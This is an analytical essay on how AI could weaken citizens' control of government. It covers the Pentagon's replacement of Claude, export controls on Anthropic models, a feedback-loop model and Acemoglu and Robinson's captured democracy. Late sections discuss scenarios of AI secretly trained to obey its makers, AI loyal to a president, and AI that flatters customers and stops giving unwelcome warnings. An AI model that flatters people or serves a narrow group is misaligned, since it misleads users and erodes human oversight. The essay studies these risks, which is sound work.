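The Pentagon had six months to stop using Claude but missed its deadline at the end of August. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analysts use to sort satellite images and other intelligence. The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that sources told the BBC staff were still using Claude a week earlier, including to support operations against Iran.

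The difference fits the idea that dependence comes from building work around a product rather than from buying it. A war and two lawsuits may also have slowed the Pentagon. Seven months is still fairly quick for replacing part of a major military system. The Pentagon could do it because Google, OpenAI and xAI were willing to supply it, so it depended on the AI industry more than on any one company. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have been in a much weaker position.

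The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026, while government lawyers were defending the ban, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

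### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both. American rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, which may be why the order had such a wide effect. Two weeks later the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

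The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the models. It lifted the controls in return for promises from Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of future models. In a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

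Anthropic complied and announced the outcome without publicly attacking the order. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more critical, saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". At the government's request, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners.

Together these cases amount to an informal licensing system. Some form of licensing may well be justified, because a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. But a licensing law would normally set out what a company has to prove, how long officials have to decide, and how to appeal. Here the company had to negotiate with the officials who could keep its product off the market, and outsiders had no way to tell whether those officials treated its competitors the same way.

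The episode also matters to other countries, because a ministry in Lisbon that runs its benefits system on an American model depends on the American government as well as on the company. The models withdrawn in June were new, so few offices can have relied on them, but Washington could also cut off a model that thousands of foreign officials use every day.

### What neither side could settle for citizens

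If Anthropic had won everything it wanted, Americans' protection from AI surveillance by the Pentagon would rest partly on the company's terms of service, which it could rewrite and which would not bind its competitors. Because the Pentagon prevailed, the limit is the law, which permits a lot. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the department can change by itself.

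Hegseth was right that elected leaders should outrank a supplier, but a cabinet secretary is only one part of an elected government. Congress has never decided whether the military may use AI to analyse Americans' data on a large scale. It did pass the laws the executive relied on, but the procurement law that decided the appeal dates from 2018, years before the debate about language models. The judges ruled on how the government may treat a supplier and had no power to decide whether the surveillance would be a good idea.

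### Ways to depend less

The cheapest remedy is a contract that lets the agency test each update, keep the old version while it does so, and move its data to another supplier. For example, a benefits office could run 1,000 past applications through the old and new models and have staff examine every case where the results differ. The European Union's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 it will ban switching charges. These rules make it easier to move data, but the office still needs people who can judge whether another model would do the job.

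Governments can easily lose their in-house technical staff. In March 2025 the US General Services Administration closed 18F, a team that helped agencies build and buy software. Britain's government has instead built its own tools for civil servants, including Consult. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that these tools ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under pay-as-you-go contracts that let the government switch models. Even a small team can therefore make a government less dependent on any one supplier, although the government still relies on the AI industry as a whole.

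A government can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The supplier can't withdraw or alter a copy that the government already has. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is making a similar change with office software, replacing Microsoft's products with open alternatives. It expected to spend €9 million on the change in 2026 and save more than €15 million in licence fees. Switching to open-weight AI might not save as much, because the models need expensive chips and skilled staff. The best open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, and many come from China, which rules them out for some governments.

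Publicly owned computers would give a government somewhere to run AI models itself. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million and has about 5,400 advanced chips, while xAI had around 200,000 in one data centre in 2025. A public machine of that size can't compete in training the most advanced models, but running an existing model for a benefits office takes far less computing power. Switzerland used a public supercomputer to train its own open model, Apertus, which was released in 2025 but is weaker than the leading commercial ones. In 2023 an American task force estimated that a national computing resource for researchers would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Governments that own such machines still depend on a few companies for the chips.

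For most offices, good contracts and a few capable staff probably offer the best value, with an open-weight model as a fallback for payments and other services that can't stop. But these remedies only strengthen the government's position with its suppliers, without giving citizens any more power over the government. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to accept a supplier's ban on mass surveillance. Citizens would be better protected if legislatures wrote such limits into law for every agency, whichever model it used.

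## How the mechanisms reinforce or check one another

Legislatures are more likely to write such limits into law if voters can press them to, and every mechanism described so far could weaken that pressure. The mechanisms could also reinforce one another. When AI raises the income of capital owners, they can spend more on winning favourable policy, such as low taxes on AI profits. People who have lost work to AI and see policy moving against them may decide that politics is pointless. If fewer of them vote or organise, politicians have less reason to refuse the owners, whose income and influence rise again.

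A loop like this can exist and still hardly matter, because it may lose most of its force each time round.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose that capital's political influence rises by 1, and that a single scale can measure influence, policy and participation. Policy shifts towards capital by a times the rise in influence. Participation falls by b times the shift in policy, and capital's influence then rises by c times the fall in participation. The first trip round the loop therefore adds abc to capital's influence, the second adds (abc)², and so on. If abc is below 1, the total is

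1 + abc + (abc)² + … = 1 / (1 − abc)

| a | b | c | Total effect of an initial shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

The feedback adds only 14% to AI's initial effect when each link passes on half of a change, but it nearly quadruples that effect when each link passes on 90%. If abc is 1 or more, the total has no limit, although in practice the fractions would eventually have to shrink because turnout can't fall below zero.

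If any one link is weak, the loop adds little to the original shift. If b is negative, because people vote more when policy favours capital, the feedback cancels part of that shift. The loop's effect therefore depends largely on whether unfavourable policy discourages people from voting or angers them into doing so.

Even a strong loop could be slow. With each link at 0.9, capital's influence takes seven trips round the loop to reach 90% of its final level. If each trip lasts one four-year election cycle, the process would take 28 years, which leaves time to notice and respond.

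Nobody has measured the fractions a, b and c together. Researchers have studied some of the links separately, but in different places and units, such as seats in American state legislatures and health budgets in Brazil, so multiplying their results would be meaningless. The best study of robots and turnout estimates how lost work affects participation rather than how unfavourable policy does, so it doesn't measure any of the three fractions.

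If AI's direct effect were very large, it could greatly weaken citizens' control even if the loop were weak. The same multiplier applies to improvements, so if the loop is strong, a reform that raises participation would have a larger effect than it first appears to.

A second loop could operate inside government offices. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that AI makes human deliberation look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more to it. Their staff then lose the skills to challenge the AI's decisions, which makes deliberation look even less worth the money. The argument is conceptual, and the Pentagon's eventual replacement of Claude suggests that such dependence need not be permanent.

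### Captured democracy

Political economists studied a version of the first loop long before the current concern about AI. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) tried to explain why extending the vote sometimes changed economic policy a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. For example, formerly enslaved men in the South gained the vote after the American Civil War, but landowners kept a plantation system based on cheap labour, partly through intimidation and lynching and partly by taking the vote away again.

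In their model, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete for control in every period:

elite's power = φ × the elite's total political spending

citizens' power = luck + η

φ is how much power each dollar buys. Luck stands for how well citizens happen to organise, which varies from one period to the next. η is the advantage that citizens get from voting, and is zero if there is no democracy. Whoever has more power sets economic policy and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. Citizens could spend money too, but in the model they don't. A member of a small elite gets a large slice of whatever the elite wins, while each of a million citizens would get a tiny slice and so leaves the spending to others.

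Suppose ten landowners each spend 5 on politics when there is no democracy. If each unit of spending gives them one unit of power (φ = 1), their power is 50. Citizens then get the vote, which gives them 20 units of power (η = 20). The landowners each raise their spending to 7, so their power is 70 and they are again 50 ahead, before luck is counted. They are as likely to get their way as before, so the only effect of the vote is that they spend more.

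The offset is exact because the landowners keep spending until the last dollar brings just one dollar of expected benefit. The benefit of that dollar depends on the size of the prize and how far ahead they are. Neither the prize nor what a dollar buys has changed, so they stop at the same lead as before.

If each dollar buys less power in a democracy, for instance because the law punishes bribery or violence, the landowning elite settle for a smaller lead over citizens and lose more often. The vote is then worth something. The elite's spending also only partly offsets the advantage democracy gives citizens (η) if each extra unit of influence costs more than the one before. If η is so large that citizens win even when they organise badly, the elite may give up spending and democracy can become permanent. But a moderate increase in η can make citizens worse off, because democracy becomes worse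 for the elite, who then spend more to escape it.

Acemoglu and Robinson then assume that overthrowing a democracy takes more power than influencing its economic policy. The result can be a captured democracy, in which elections continue but policy favours the elite even more often than under a dictatorship. The elite spends more in a democracy because the spending also gives it a chance to end democracy. Citizens still prefer democracy because it gives them some public services they would not otherwise get. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the comparison with dictatorship depends on their mathematical assumptions. It is also possible that the elite wins often in a captured democracy, but no more often than under a dictatorship.

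The evidence from Brazil's voting machines and the Voting Rights Act fits a partial offset better than a complete one, because spending moved towards the new voters. The act also took away the literacy test, one of the local elite's tools, and in the model this loss lowers φ.

The model needs one change before it can be applied to AI. Its elite profits by holding wages down, which would be worth less if machines did most of the work, but owners of AI would have other things to gain, such as low taxes on capital and control of public contracts. With that change, the model predicts that the elite will control policy more often when it has more to gain, when each dollar buys more power and when it has fewer members. AI could plausibly create all three conditions. The model's least realistic assumption about AI companies is that the elite is a single group that wants one thing.

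Getting more people to vote may not be enough, because owners could respond by spending more. Acemoglu and Robinson recommend combining political reform with limits on what the elite can do with its money, or with economic changes that make control less profitable. Competition between AI companies would be one such change. A heavy tax on AI profits would have a drawback, because owners would have more to gain from taking control and repealing it.

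### Concentrated power without a coup

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, imagines what a captured democracy with advanced AI might look like. In her scenario, the American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger between the two largest, but the council's economic models, which run on one of those companies' systems, forecast disaster, and the plan to block it fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council but don't bother, because every important decision already goes their way.

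The scenario combines the state's dependence on AI revenue with its dependence on AI advice. Hadshar adds that people may also lose the ability to work out what is happening. Events could move too fast to follow, or the AI systems people rely on for news and advice could favour the companies that built them.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a version closer to ordinary politics. She doesn't expect the United States to abolish the vote, but in her scenario parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over who will hand out the most money, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of owners decides foreign policy and investment.

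Hadshar thinks wealth would bring more power than it does today, mainly because AI makes it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire with a huge project now has to recruit people, organise them and persuade them that the project is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power instead, without the risk of workers resigning in protest. This would raise *a* in the loop.

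In the same interview, in December 2025, she said that if AI stopped improving, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power. AI has improved a great deal since then, but states and companies still need large numbers of people, so her account remains a forecast. It is most useful for showing that citizens' control of the state could weaken without voters losing anything they would notice.

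### Why a repair can create a new weakness

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may repair one system by relying more on another. Replacing lost wages with state payments, for example, makes people more dependent on the government.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a way to limit that dependence. The government would use AI taxes to make a one-time payment to everyone, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so their income wouldn't need a new political decision every year. Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights also need a state to enforce them. Property rights already depend on the state, as a response to him pointed out, but a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments could not.

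The same difficulty arises between governments and companies. An audit could check whether a company has secretly trained its AI to obey its own executives, which would make a corporate takeover harder. Hadshar points out that the audit would also remove a well-meaning company's means of disabling a system that a government was abusing. Qureshi, who interviewed her, called this the problem of who watches the watchmen. There may be no perfect answer, but constitutions have dealt with it for centuries by dividing power among bodies that can each obstruct the others.

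### What works against the loop

Companies and rich donors want different things. When groups such as the two AI networks of 2026 are evenly matched, much of their spending cancels out. This lowers a only on questions that divide them. For example, donors to both networks would lose from a high tax on AI profits, so citizens could not count on either network to argue for one. A rivalry between owners protects the public best when one side needs voters' support to win.

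Backlash can make b smaller or even negative. The local votes against data centres show that people will organise against AI when they have something specific to vote on, but they don't show that this raises turnout. Hadshar also argues that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a tiny group took control, and so has a reason to prevent it. But people may not act together, even with that reason. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the citizens have such a motive and still leave the spending to others.

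Courts, parties and unions mostly act on c, by making it harder for owners to profit from low participation. They can do this because they don't need everyone's attention at once. A court can stop an unlawful scheme, as with Robodebt, without waiting for most voters to take an interest. These institutions also outlast the conditions that created them, which leaves more time to respond. But some are easier to weaken than others. Robots have already weakened American unions, and a benefits office can obey a court order only if it has enough staff.

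Citizens can use AI too. It can help a tenants' association read a 300-page planning document or find other associations with the same complaint. Hadshar thinks that if AI made it easy for large numbers of people to coordinate, the majority could become more powerful than it has ever been. Citizens lack coordination in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, so making it easier could matter more than any of the other checks.

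Owners will have much more AI than citizens, however. Suppose a tenants' association can afford 10 hours of AI work a week and a developer can afford 10,000. The extra hours give the developer an enormous advantage, but perhaps not a thousandfold one, because a planning committee will only read so much. The association gains most where it previously had no competent help, and least where more computing power keeps producing better results, as it might in designing thousands of personalised messages to voters. AI also won't help people who don't know there is something to oppose.

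### Rule by a few, or loss of control by everyone

Most of these mechanisms shift influence from ordinary citizens to other people. Election spending favours donors, lobbying and investment favour companies, and low turnout favours those who still vote. A state that no longer needs its people's work is free to serve whoever runs or finances it. If AI systems do what their owners and operators want, a few people end up ruling.

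The owners could also lose control of their machines through delegation. Directors who can no longer follow or replace the AI that runs their company are in the same position as a ministry that can't function without its supplier. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the leaders of a few states and companies would let this happen, because truthful AI could warn them and there would be few enough of them to make a deal.

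Kulveit replied that people at the top of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they control it. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight. He compared future officials to the British king, who can't spend the money the tax authority still collects in his name.

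Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II was overthrown. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as an example of gradual drift, but the monarchy still shows that formal power can long outlive actual power, as it would have to in a captured democracy.

One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which they no longer control their AI. Once some accept it, others may have to do the same to keep up. This is possible, but it assumes that leaders care very little about the distant future and can't agree to slow down.

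The most detailed scenario for such a failure comes from the critic's notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It involves about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree on a remedy, and many of them no longer believe there is a problem. The notes describe this scenario as coherent but still unlikely.

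If that scenario is roughly right, having many competing AI companies makes it harder for a few people to rule, but also harder for anyone to stop a race that the companies are all losing. Breaking up AI companies would therefore reduce the first danger but might worsen the second, unless governments could set rules for all of them. Rule by a few seems the more likely outcome, because fewer things have to go wrong for it to happen.

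### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

| What to watch | Worrying change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share and taxes on work | Both fall much faster than before AI | A temporary boom in profits |
| Large political donors | Donors who used to oppose one another back the same AI and tax bills | Voters also want those bills |
| Turnout | It falls in places that lost jobs to AI but not in similar places | Less competitive elections there |
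| Unions and candidates | Fewer members and candidates come from occupations that AI affects | A decline that began before AI |
| Laws on AI and capital | Companies start to win on issues that voters follow closely | Voters have changed their minds |
| Government offices | Staff miss more planted errors and can't do the work without AI | The planted errors are harder to spot |

A change in one of these signs may show only that one mechanism is at work. A loop should also produce changes in a particular order. Researchers could check, for example, whether policy moved towards capital first in the American states where capital's share of income had risen most, whether participation then fell more in those states than elsewhere, and whether capital then gained more. This would take several election cycles of data, so governments that waited for a clear answer might act too late. The last sign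 in the table is quicker to check, because an office can test its own staff within a week.

None of these signs can show that a loss of influence is permanent, because influence can recover from a low level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents people's influence at a given time as a number between 0 and 1, and treats the chance of losing it permanently as a separate quantity. Stronger evidence of a lasting loss would be a clear majority repeatedly electing governments to reverse these trends and seeing no change in policy. Even that evidence would need careful interpretation in the United States, where policy changes with popular support often failed long before AI could have been the reason.
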